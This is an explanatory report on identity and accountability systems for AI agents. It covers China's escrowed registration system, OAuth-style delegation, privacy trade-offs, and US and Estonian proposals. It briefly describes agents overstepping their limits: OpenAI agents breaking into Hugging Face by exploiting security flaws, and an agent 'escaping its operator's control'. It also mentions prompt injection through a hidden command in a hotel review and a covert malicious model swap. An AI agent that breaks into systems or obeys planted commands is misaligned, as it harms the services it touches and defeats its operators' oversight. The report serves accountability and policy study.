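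In China's system, as He and colleagues describe it, a service of the Ministry of Public Security first checks the user's identity once, including with a face scan. For each new agent, the user then registers a public key with the State Information Center, a government institution, which issues a credential showing that a verified person is behind the agent. The credential does not name that person, and the two bodies each hold only half of the information needed to find out who it is. Companies go through a separate check against official business records.

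A state can identify people more reliably than a travel company or a ledger can, but the person it identifies may not be the one in charge of the agent. A criminal could pay or pressure someone to register agents in their own name, and investigators who traced those agents would find the recruit instead of the criminal. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, as happened with earlier real-name schemes. Checking identity only once makes this easier, because a recruit who has passed the check can keep registering agents.

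State IDs may also not work in other countries. He and colleagues expect countries with strong legal protections to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, which would divide agents into separate national or regional markets. A hotel in Lisbon might have no practical way to use a credential that only a Chinese court can trace. The researchers say the system has been built and is planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, but they report no measurements from real use.

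Several issuers can each do part of the job. A state or business register could confirm that the travel company exists, the domain system could connect the company to its keys, and the company could issue codes for its own instances. The hotel would then know which company it was dealing with, but would still have to trust that company about what `c02` is.

### Showing that the user gave permission

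If the Lisbon customer later denies having made the booking, the hotel needs evidence that the customer allowed the agent to make it. The travel company's signature does not show that the customer wanted a room.

A *delegated credential* provides this. The usual kind on the web is a token issued through OAuth, the system behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. Suppose the customer logs in to their loyalty account with the hotel and approves bookings of up to €900. The hotel sends them back to the travel company's site and gives the agent a token that records the approval, which the agent presents when it books. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that such a token can name both the customer and the software acting for them. The digital authorisation that South and colleagues proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* is another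 delegated credential.

Many organisations use much cruder methods. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% run their agents on shared API keys and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. Others let agents use a person's credentials. If the travel agent logged in with the customer's password, the hotel's records would show that the customer made the booking, and neither side could easily prove otherwise.

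Permission becomes harder to check when one agent passes it to another. If the customer allows the main agent to spend €2,000 on the whole trip, the main agent should let the hotel sub-agent spend no more than €900, and only on a room. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each step in the chain may reduce the permissions but never add to them. They judge that OAuth handles a single step well but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. The hotel could therefore confirm that the customer authorised the main agent, but would have to take the travel company's word that the main agent authorised `c02`.

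Websites that deal with a widely used agent may also be unable to prove which user approved an action. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. A shop that has only dealt with Ezra cannot prove which client approved a disputed purchase. In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework that would let websites learn more about the user behind an agent without always learning their name. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one tool, a hashed user ID, which is a scrambled code that lets a website single out one account behind a shared agent. The shop could use this code to tell that two orders came from the same client, but not to prove that the client had approved either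 of them.

Even a perfect token records only what the user allowed, not whether the user would want a particular action. The customer may have approved any booking under €900 and still be unhappy that the agent chose a hotel an hour from the sea.

### What a valid signature does not prove

The faulty hotel sub-agent could correctly sign all of the hundreds of requests it sends each minute. Cloudflare has had this problem with the bots it verifies. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), the company says that identity alone does not guarantee responsible behaviour, and it introduces continuous checks on whether verified bots follow websites' instructions. Those instructions include robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages to avoid, and the standard error code for "too many requests", which the hotel's server would send to `c02`.

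A signature also doesn't show that an agent is still following its user's wishes. If a hotel review contains a hidden command and the sub-agent obeys it, the company's software will sign the resulting requests as usual. Chan and colleagues consider having a trusted third party read an agent's history while it runs, look for such commands and add a certificate to the ID if it finds none. The third party would see everything the customer had told the agent, which many customers would not accept. It could instead test how the agent behaves and link the results to the ID. Either check would describe the agent only at the time it was done, and the next page the agent read could change its behaviour.

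The model behind an ID can change too. Ramil and colleagues worry that an owner could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. The signatures would remain valid because the key stays the same. The researchers propose comparing the agent's behaviour with a record of how the registered model normally performs, which might reveal the swap.

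An ID can contain false information from the start. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a standard card on which an agent's operator publishes its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The hotel could compare the stated rate with the much higher rate in its logs and see that something was wrong. But the operator writes the card, and a signature on it would prove only who made the claims. Chan and colleagues suggest regular audits to check whether the attributes in an ID are accurate.

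Finally, a thief who copies the travel company's private key can produce signatures that nobody can tell from the company's own. A security chip makes the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer may still be able to use the chip to sign messages. Under Web Bot Auth, the company can remove the stolen key from its published list, but websites that saved the old list will keep accepting the key until they update their copy.

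In the meantime, the evidence implicates the wrong party. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to show where the ID system failed. They recommend that anyone who can see an ID should also be able to see whether it has been compromised, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

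An ID's rightful holder can also misuse it by lending it to someone else. Chan and colleagues expect some users to refuse to lend theirs, because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. This risk is a weaker deterrent when the holder keeps the ID and makes a purchase for someone else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager.

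## Keeping the user private but traceable

An agent ID without the customer's name can still expose the customer, because the same ID appears in the logs of every service the agent visits. Websites track people similarly with cookies, small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later. An advertising company with cookies on thousands of sites can piece together what one person reads and buys. Agent IDs would make this easier, since any two services that log the same ID could compare records. People can delete their cookies, but a customer of the travel company may have no way to change the ID the company sends.

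One of the records may eventually reveal who the customer is. He et al. point out that when an agent books one household's appointments, its actions reveal which household it serves, and no identity system can prevent this. Once one service has matched a name to the identifying code, it can share the name with every other service that has logged the code. Those services can then link the name to their records of visits, including old ones.

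Incident reports can reveal private details too. Suppose the hotel reports that `c02` asked 400 times a minute for step-free rooms near a dialysis clinic. Anyone who reads the report learns something about a guest's health. The hotel could report only a category, such as "excessive requests", but an engineer looking for the cause would learn less from it.

The travel company's register is even more sensitive, because a thief who copied it could match the company's identifiers in any service's logs to users' names. Chan and colleagues add that a legal investigation could give a government access to IDs, and that anyone who obtains a user's identity may pass it on, deliberately or not. They suggest that attaching a user's identity to an ID may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI system connects to critical infrastructure, and that perhaps only government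 authorities should be able to read that identity. Deleting old entries from the register would limit the damage from a leak, but the travel company could no longer trace old complaints.

### One ID or four

Suppose the main agent in the Lisbon example deals with four services itself and shows each of them the code `booker1:a40`.

| Service | What it logs next to the code |
|---|---|
| Airline | Two seats to Lisbon, 14 to 21 March |
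| Hotel | A double room with step-free access for the same week |
| Car hire firm | A car with hand controls |
| Insurer | A quote for a traveller with kidney disease |

Each record reveals only a little, but combined they describe two people travelling together, at least one of them disabled or seriously ill, whose home may be empty for a week in March.

The shared code also helps the services deal with misconduct. If the agent reserves 50 rooms and 50 cars and then abandons them all, the hotel and the car hire firm might each blame a glitch. By comparing codes, they could see that the same agent was responsible and warn the airline before it lost 50 seats.

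The travel company could instead give the agent a different code for each service. For example, it could put the instance code, the service's name and a secret number through a one-way function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but is practically impossible to reverse. The hotel would see the same code on every visit, but the car hire firm would see a different one.

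| | One ID for all four services | A different ID for each service |
|---|---|---|
| Can the hotel recognise the agent on its next visit? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the hotel and the car hire firm connect their complaints? | Yes | No |
| Can the four services use the ID to build a joint profile? | Yes | No |
| Can the travel company connect the complaints? | Yes | Yes, from its register |

With separate IDs, the services depend on the travel company to notice that two complaints concern the same agent, and a dishonest company could ignore the pattern. The operator of an independent register could match the complaints instead, but could then also build the profile that separate IDs keep the services from building.

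Separate codes also do little for privacy if another identifier stays the same. If the agent uses its own signing key everywhere, the services can match its requests by the key's fingerprint. If three sub-agents have different codes but all link to `a40`, the services can match them by that parent link. Signing every customer's requests with one company key protects privacy better, because the key doesn't distinguish one customer from another.

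People usually give the airline and the hotel a name and a payment card when they book. So service-specific IDs protect people mainly while they search and compare prices, or when they use services that don't need a name.

*Selective disclosure* reduces what each service learns. The user holds a signed credential with several attributes and reveals only the ones a service needs. In one common format, the issuer signs a list of scrambled codes, one for each attribute, and the user reveals the values behind some of them. The car hire firm could check that a driver is over 25 without seeing their date of birth, if the issuer included "over 25" as a separate attribute.

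### Ranking and refusing users

If IDs link to users' past incidents, a service could use those incidents to score users, then demand a deposit from those with low scores or refuse to serve them.

Such a score could penalise people for faults in their software. The Lisbon customer did nothing to cause the flood of requests, but it might still count against them. A simple count of incidents would also penalise frequent users. If one in 100 of every user's bookings goes wrong, a person who books 200 trips a year for a small firm will have about two incidents on record, while someone who books four trips has a 96% chance of having none. Using the rate of incidents would be fairer to the frequent user, but four trouble-free bookings would still be very weak evidence that the other person is more careful.

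Some people may be unable to get an ID at all. He and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who fails the face scan in China's system loses access to services that require the credential, and they cite evidence that face recognition works less well for some demographic groups. The government can also put a user on a blocklist, and the researchers say nobody has settled how that person could appeal. Registration is voluntary under current law, but they expect the pressure to register to grow as more services require an ID.

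### How China's system divides the record

The Chinese system is meant to hide users from businesses while allowing the authorities to trace them. He and colleagues, who include the system's architect and staff of the institutions that operate it, described it in July 2026. It is for agents that people run on their own computer, phone or cloud server, so suppose that the Lisbon customer now has a personal assistant of this kind instead of using the travel company's. Registration works as follows:

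1. The customer opens an app from the State Information Center, which redirects them to the identity service of the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The ministry verifies the customer's identity and sends the center a confirmation and a reference number. The number is always the same for this customer and the center, but the ministry gives other organisations different numbers for the same person.
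3. The center creates a digital identifier for the customer without learning their name.
4. The customer installs the center's connection software and registers the agent's public key. The center issues a credential that links this key to the customer's digital identifier.
5. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which administers the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

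A hotel that checks the agent's credential sees neither the name nor the reference number.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the customer's verified identity | Any record of the customer's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number, the customer's digital identifier, and the agents' keys and addresses | The customer's identity |
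| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to the customer |
| Hotel | Proof that this agent made certain calls | Any link to the customer |

To trace the agent, a legal authority first orders the center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to identify the person the number belongs to. Only the authority sees both answers.

Because the center holds the agent records and the ministry's service holds the names, a thief who broke into only one of them would not learn which name belongs to which agent. He and his colleagues present this as an answer to security researchers' long-standing objection that any system built for lawful access gives attackers a single valuable target. The researchers also warn that once such systems are built, they come to seem normal and are hard to remove. The builders of the Chinese design admit that it does not address this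 second concern.

It also does not prevent the profiling in the Lisbon example. Organisations cannot use the reference number to compare records about a person, but the agent's address is public and the same everywhere, so the four services could use it to combine their logs. The State Information Center can learn more, because one reference number covers all of a person's agents. It could group them into a single profile, which the ministry could then match to a name. A separate number for each agent would prevent this but would make tracing and revocation more complicated.

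### What prevents misuse by the state

The builders describe the separation between the two agencies as institutional and not cryptographic. It depends on laws and procedures, and the software cannot block an improper order. He et al. state that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. If the law allowed bulk requests, the authorities could match names to agents in bulk.

The system doesn't notify people when someone traces them. Each agency can log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check who was traced and why, since that would require both halves of the secret. The researchers mainly claim that the design makes tracing harder and leaves evidence at two agencies. They say the system still needs an independent overseer, expiry dates on tracing powers, and published trace totals from both agencies, which could reveal mass tracing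 without naming anyone.

The paper includes the harshest description of its own proposal: "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". Its response is that the design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the tracing authority. It leaves open whether courts in China do so, although the whole case for using the system there depends on it.

Yifan He also has an interest in the answer because he runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. According to *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024), Red Date built an earlier identity system with a subsidiary of the Ministry of Public Security. One company has therefore had close ties to both sides of the separation, though this is not evidence that anyone has improperly combined the two halves.

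### Has the system launched?

News coverage up to early December 2026 gave no sign that the launch planned for the third quarter had happened, and no measurements or independent assessment of the system appeared to be public. CNNIC and two partners released a domain-name system for agents in April, according to gmt8press' *Intelligent entity internet domain system and AI intelligent entity gateway system released* (2026), but it is unclear whether this is the addressing part of the same system.

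He and his colleagues have promised to publish usage figures, including the number of traces, if the government clears them for release. They say a low number of traces would not prove success, because it might only mean that few people use the system. Outsiders will have trouble checking the figures, since the system is closed and nobody else can reproduce it.

Chinese authorities have meanwhile gone ahead with other schemes. Lin and Zhang (2026) reported in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that the organisers of a July conference in Beijing issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents under a new set of national standards. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* describes a November notice from the industry ministry under which agents on phones, tablets and wearable devices should carry a unique code based on these standards. etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制*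 (2026) says the market regulator intends to make the identity-code standards mandatory in due course. This suggests that carrying some form of agent ID in China may not remain voluntary, though it would not necessarily make anyone register with the system that He and colleagues describe.

China has also issued rules, effective 1 March 2027, for a blockchain-based digital identity whose private key the user holds. The rules encourage using this identity to identify agents. unwire.hk's *內地數碼身份新規 2027 年 3 月 1 日施行 港澳居民可憑回鄉證申請* (2026) reports that they forbid services from using identity-check records for profiling or targeted marketing, and from linking a user's identifier to their other account data without good reason. These restrictions use law to address the problem that service-specific IDs address technically, and they depend on enforcement. Applying for the identity is voluntary, but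 unwire.hk questions how much choice people will have once many services use it.

How these schemes will fit together is unclear. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan does not yet prescribe how to authenticate agents or establish their authority to act for users.

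### Who can reveal the user's name

He and colleagues compare their arrangement, escrow by the state, with two others. In the first, users hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal in each transaction, as in the EU's digital identity wallet. In the second, several parties share the power to reveal a user's identity, and cryptography prevents them from doing so unless enough of them cooperate.

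A simple way to share a secret like this is to use a straight line on a graph. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point elsewhere on the line. A single point is compatible with every possible height, so one holder learns nothing about the secret. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. Designers can require three or more holders by using a curve that takes more points to determine.

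| Arrangement | Who can reveal the user | Whom it protects against | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-held credential | The user | Companies or officials who want more than the user agrees to show | A user who causes harm can refuse to cooperate |
| Escrow by the state | An authority that can compel both agencies | Companies, and a thief or dishonest employee at one agency | The state can misuse its power |
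| Cryptographic split | Enough of the holders acting together | Companies, and officials who control too few holders | Holders may answer to the same government, or be unavailable for a legitimate trace |

User-held credentials may protect against the state less well than the table suggests. EU law forbids issuers of wallet credentials from tracking users without their explicit permission. He and colleagues argue that the technology does not enforce this, because a credential carries the same issuer signature each time the user presents it. If a service passed a record to the issuer, the issuer could recognise its own signature and find the user. Single-use credentials would prevent two services from matching signatures, but the issuer could still recognise each one.

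The criticism is fair, though it comes from the builders of a rival system. Tracking a wallet user this way without permission would be illegal, whereas the Chinese authorities can trace an agent's user with two lawful orders.

He and colleagues concede that the cryptographic split resists abuse best of the three. It would require institutions across the country to manage and replace their shares of the key, and China would also have to rebuild its national authentication service. They expect the state to appoint the key holders in practice, so the holders' independence would again depend on politics. A court, a privacy regulator and a lawyers' association would probably be harder to pressure than three ministries.

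They choose between user-held credentials and escrow by asking whether users have more to fear from companies or from the state. They favour escrow if the greater threat is companies and user-held credentials if it is the state, though serious legal consequences can change the answer. They advise against escrow altogether where courts cannot restrain the authority. But some people need protection from both companies and the state. A journalist whose agent books a trip to meet a source may want to hide the trip from both advertisers and the police.

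### Does a victim need to know who did it?

He and colleagues argue that when an agent commits fraud, breaks a contract or injures someone, only a reliable way to trace it to a specific legal person has legal force. Watching an anonymous agent closely does not give the victim anyone to sue. A bad reputation may warn others, but it doesn't compensate the victim, and no preventive measure stops every harm.

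For lawsuits this is nearly true by definition, since a court needs someone it can order to pay, but that person need not be the user. In the original Lisbon example, the travel company signs its agents' requests, so the hotel could claim against the company without ever learning the customer's name. If the customer was at fault, the company could try to recover the money from them. Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to serial numbers on consumer products, which help with recalls and liability. A manufacturer can recall a product without working out which individual did something wrong. These cases fit the claim made by He and colleagues, who count companies as legal persons, but the cases weaken the argument for making every user traceable.

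Some victims receive compensation even though nobody identifies the person responsible. A bank may reverse a fraudulent payment, or an insurer may cover the loss. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by untraceable drivers. A similar fund could pay people harmed by untraceable agents. The claim is therefore too strong if "remedy" includes compensation from anyone other than the person responsible.

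Identifying a specific person doesn't guarantee compensation, either. That person may have no money, live abroad or have lent their identity to the real culprit. In the Chinese system, the victim also can't look up the user and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. This is a drawback that He and colleagues accept because private lookups would also help the companies that the system is supposed to protect users from.

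A hotel that has lost €300 on abandoned bookings might struggle to interest the authorities. A deployer or insurer that had agreed in advance to cover such losses would help it more. But if someone uses their own agent for serious fraud and no company is behind it, a sealed record of their identity may be the victim's best chance of finding someone to sue.

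## Getting agents to carry IDs

An agent ID mostly benefits the people the agent deals with. In the Lisbon example, an ID would let the hotel trace and block the faulty sub-agent. The travel company would have to issue the ID and the customer would leave a clearer trail, so neither has an obvious reason to adopt one voluntarily.

Identifying an agent can work against its user. A shop that knows its visitor is an agent can turn it away or show it a different page. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects sellers to tailor content to agents, often just to win a sale but sometimes to trick an agent into buying something its user never approved. Chan and colleagues add that advertisers and political groups could recognise a long-lived agent by its ID and try to influence what it buys or recommends.

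An honest deployer has some reasons to use IDs. If it signs its agents' requests, it can argue that a flood of unsigned requests in its name came from someone else. A good record might also win its agents better treatment. But these benefits depend on services checking IDs, and services have little reason to do so while few agents carry them. Chan and colleagues therefore look to governments, services and other counterparties to provide the incentive.

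### What services and governments can do

The simplest incentive is a rate limit. Suppose the hotel answers 60 requests a minute from an agent with a valid ID and five a minute from any other automated visitor. A booking agent that needs 120 answers to compare rooms and dates would take two minutes with an ID and 24 without one, so the travel company would probably sign its requests. An attacker could get around the limit by spreading unsigned requests across 40 rented IP addresses. The hotel couldn't tell that they came from the same agent, so it would answer 200 a minute.

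A service can also give agents a separate means of access. In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed requiring IDs in plugins, which are software that lets an AI system use a service directly. Agents at the time had trouble operating ordinary web pages, so access to a reliable plugin was a good reason to carry an ID. This incentive is weaker now that agents can use pages designed for people, as those in Wang's experiment did. Anyone can also write a plugin that doesn't require an ID, so Chan and colleagues suggest that providers may have to restrict the service itself.

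Services could also offer convenience, for example by letting agents that present an ID skip a CAPTCHA. Large companies could refuse to deal with agents without IDs. A personal assistant could check the IDs of other agents and refuse an exchange that looked unsafe.

Governments could make some of these checks compulsory. Chan and colleagues would put the duty on services whose actions have serious consequences, such as banks, rather than on the agents. This makes enforcement easier, because a regulator can fine a bank even if nobody knows who runs the agent.

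### The HTTPS comparison

The proposers of agent IDs take HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic that depends on certificates, as their model for adoption. No central authority forced websites to use HTTPS. Chan and colleagues attribute its spread to growing awareness of its security benefits and to pressure from browser makers, search engines and other organisations. Browsers warned visitors about sites without it, which put those sites at a disadvantage.

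A browser can reliably warn users about a site without HTTPS because it always knows whether the site uses it. A missing agent ID is a less reliable reason for a warning. A hotel, for example, can't be sure whether a visitor without an ID is a person or an agent posing as one. If it refuses everyone without an ID, it loses its human guests, but if it admits everyone who seems human, agents have a reason to imitate people.

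Chan and colleagues suggested that services ask for an ID only from visitors that fail a CAPTCHA or a similar test. They saw this as temporary, because software was already getting better at passing such tests. A service can enforce an ID requirement only on agents it detects, and Cloudflare's bot detection missed most of the agents in Wang's experiment.

Website owners also had more to gain from HTTPS. An online shop that adopted it protected its own customers' card numbers, whereas an agent's ID mainly protects other people. Because most people use one of a few browsers, the companies that make them could put pressure on nearly every website at once, but agents deal with millions of separate services. Cloudflare and Akamai, which check signatures for many websites, could exert similar pressure, though this would also give them a lot of power over which agents can use the web.

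Finally, a browser can reject an invalid certificate automatically, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what information in an agent's ID would justify refusing to deal with the agent. An incident last month might justify turning away an agent that is trying to move money, but not one that is only checking the price of a room.

### Where to require an ID

*IDs for AI Systems* advises against requiring IDs universally, because they impose costs and their wider effects are uncertain. It suggests two areas where a requirement might be justified.

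The first is large financial transactions, including purchases, share trading and transfers. A bank could use IDs to filter out agents that are likely to make costly mistakes and to investigate when something goes wrong. It would have to design the threshold carefully. If it required an ID for payments above €5,000, an agent could make six payments of €900 instead, and the bank would need another way to link them.

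The second is contacting people through telephone services, online messaging or crowdwork platforms, where workers do small tasks for pay. An agent that persuades people to act for it can have effects well beyond its own software.

Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without an ID, perhaps with tighter limits. A hotel, for example, could let any agent look up room prices but require an ID for a group booking worth €10,000. The advice is harder to apply to a phone company. In their scenario about scam calls, the researchers consider requiring an ID before an agent gets a telephone connection at all. Under that rule, an agent without an ID could not get even limited service.

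### What American bills would require

Several bills before the US Congress deal with agents. Their sponsors all talk about accountability, but the bills impose very different duties.

Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as still pending there. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) presents the bill as an attempt to protect consumers and increase competition, and compares it to a 1968 ruling that made American telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices.

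The bill would give users of large online platforms the right to appoint an agent of their choice. In the June text, published as the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a platform counts as large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. If the travel company wanted its agents to book through such a platform, the process would be as follows:

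1. The company registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may let it vouch for its own compliance.
2. The FTC or an approved certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The platform gives the company's agents access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It may set usage limits and charge for heavy use, in proportion to its costs and risks.
4. The platform may refuse an agent if the company hasn't registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or if the customer has withdrawn consent.
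5. The FTC can remove the company from the register if it or one of its agents breaks the bill's rules, such as the ban on using customers' data for advertising.

The register lists companies, not individual agents. The travel company would sign up once, and the hotel sub-agent `c02` would have no entry of its own. But the company would have to keep real-time records of what its agents did and show them to the customer on request. It would also need the customer's specific permission before passing the job to an agent run by another company.

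More detailed identification could come later through technical standards. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, 180 days to identify or write them. The standards would cover how to verify an agent's identity and registration, communicate revocations in real time and keep auditable records.

The registration duty applies to agents that use the platforms' official interfaces. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. The Lisbon hotel would also be too small to count as a large platform.

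Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards that help organisations find the agents on their own networks, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them and cut off their access. The identity check should rest on verifiable evidence and "not just a vendor's word", according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most other organisations and that NIST would have a year to write them.

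The standards would do much less than Gottheimer's description suggests. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes him as promising "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". A driver needs a licence to use any public road, but a private company outside federal contracting could ignore the standards and keep running its agents.

NIST has begun work on agent identity without waiting for either bill. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on how organisations could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software and AI agents, and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. Such a project could show companies how to identify agents, but NIST cannot require them to do so.

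Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the **AI Agent Accountability Act** on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offenders. The article doesn't mention any requirement to give agents IDs.

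The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), explains the gap the bill is meant to fill. Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. In November, the firm found no federal statute on liability for agents, though ordinary contract, negligence and consumer law already covers much of what agents do.

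Liability could still make IDs more attractive. A travel company that might have to pay for its agents' break-ins would want to prove which agents were its own, and its insurer might insist on it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would discourage the use of agents unless deployers could manage and insure the risk. But liability could also make IDs less attractive to a careless company, which might not want its agents traced back to it.

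The **Stealth Bot Prohibition Act**, a House bill, comes closer to directly requiring agents to identify themselves. MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* reports that it would make AI web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit. Crawlers collect pages, often in bulk, so it is less clear whether the requirement would cover an agent that visits a site to book one room.

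### Estonia's plan

Estonia's AI strategy, eesti.ai, has proposed digital IDs for agents with a high level of decision-making power. The strategy launched in 2026 with the backing of the Government Office. CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes the ID as a tracking number for what an agent has done, combined with a log of its riskier permissions, such as moving money, publishing documents or editing code.

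The advisory board had not finished the plan at the time of that report, so it is unclear which agents would qualify, whether registration would be compulsory and whether each instance would get its own number. Estonia already provides all its government services online, so it could probably test agent IDs in those services first. China has gone further, with a registration system and national identity codes for agents.

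The table compares what the five proposals would mean for the Lisbon trip if the travel company and the hotel were in the country concerned.

| Proposal | Main duty | Would `c02` need its own ID? | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers register to use large platforms' interfaces | No, unless later standards require it | In a Senate committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST writes standards, and federal agencies and contractors apply them | Not unless a federal agency or contractor runs it, and then it depends on the standards | Introduced in the House in September 2026 |
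| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers answer for hacking | No | Announced in October 2026 |
| Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | AI crawlers disclose who they are and why they are visiting | Probably not, if it only books rooms | Introduced in the House |
| Estonia's plan | Powerful agents receive a digital ID | Possibly, if its permission to spend money qualifies | Unfinished plan |

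### How many agents identify themselves

For now, identification is mostly voluntary and uncommon. Few of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* give websites a reliable way to check who is visiting, and none is known to give them a verifiable ID for each instance. The index counts products rather than visits, so the share of agent traffic that websites can verify may be very different. Other companies have also since started to sign some of their traffic.

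Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows why a company might not want its agent to identify itself. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customer's permission was not a substitute for Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

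If Comet's agent had announced itself, Amazon could have blocked it. A law that only required agents to identify themselves would make such blocking easier, including by platforms that want to protect their own shopping assistants from competition. The AI AGENT Act combines registration with a right of access, which would give a company like Perplexity a reason to identify its agent. But the agent would have to use Amazon's official interface, and Amazon could still refuse it on security grounds, subject to an appeal to the FTC.

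### Agents on people's own computers

Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop has no deployer to issue an ID. With Web Bot Auth, they could issue one themselves by buying a domain, publishing a key there and signing each request. This would be manageable for a programmer but not for most people. The domain would also let websites link all of the person's signed requests.

The free service that Chan and colleagues imagine would work with existing software for running agents, such as AutoGen, and request IDs automatically. Deciding what the service should check is difficult. Let's Encrypt can issue website certificates without human review because it only has to confirm that the applicant controls a domain, which a computer can test. A computer can't so easily test whether an agent's owner will respond to a complaint. If the service checked nothing about the owner, it would be as open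 to Sybil attacks as a public ledger.

CPO Magazine mentions a toolkit from World (formerly Worldcoin) that lets an agent prove that a human manages it. This might reassure a website's operator that the agent isn't an abandoned program, but it wouldn't necessarily tell the operator whom to contact about a flood of requests.

The AI AGENT Act draft treats a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider, so they would have to register with the FTC like any company. Some of a provider's duties make little sense in this case. For example, the draft forbids a provider's agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, but the provider and the user are the same person. The draft also doesn't specify whether a new registrant could start using the interface immediately or would have to wait for the evaluation, which could take up to 180 days.

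Some agents will never carry an ID, however easy it becomes. A spammer gains nothing from one, and the owner of a computer can remove any code that attaches it. Other owners may refuse for privacy reasons. Employees also start agents without telling their employers, who then can't register them. This is one reason the Stop Rogue AI Act begins with an inventory.

ID requirements are even harder to apply to an agent that escapes its operator's control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by exploiting security flaws, so a rule requiring visitors to show an ID when they used official channels would not have affected them.

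### Would ID requirements close the web to small developers?

Anyone can write a program that visits public websites, although some sites will block it. An ID requirement could make this much harder for students, hobbyists and small companies, even if the same rules applied to everyone. If registration, audits and legal advice cost every provider €20,000 a year, a company with a million customers would pay two cents per customer, while one with 100 customers would pay €200 per customer.

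The companies that check IDs could also favour certain agents. A platform with its own shopping assistant has a reason to find fault with a competitor's ID. If most websites left the decision to a few security companies, a small developer rejected by one of them could lose access to much of the web.

Chan and colleagues would reduce these risks by requiring IDs only where the stakes are high, keeping some access for agents without them and making IDs free to obtain. The AI AGENT Act draft would restrict the platforms directly:

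- a platform that refuses an agent under its security standards must explain why to the provider and report the refusal to the FTC;
- the provider gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and can appeal to the FTC;
- a platform that gives its own agent a special interface must offer competitors an equivalent one;
- no certification body may belong to a single platform or agent provider, or get most of its revenue from one.

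These rules would apply only to the largest platforms. Enforcement might also be slow. Goodman notes that the EU has had difficulty enforcing similar requirements against Apple and Meta.

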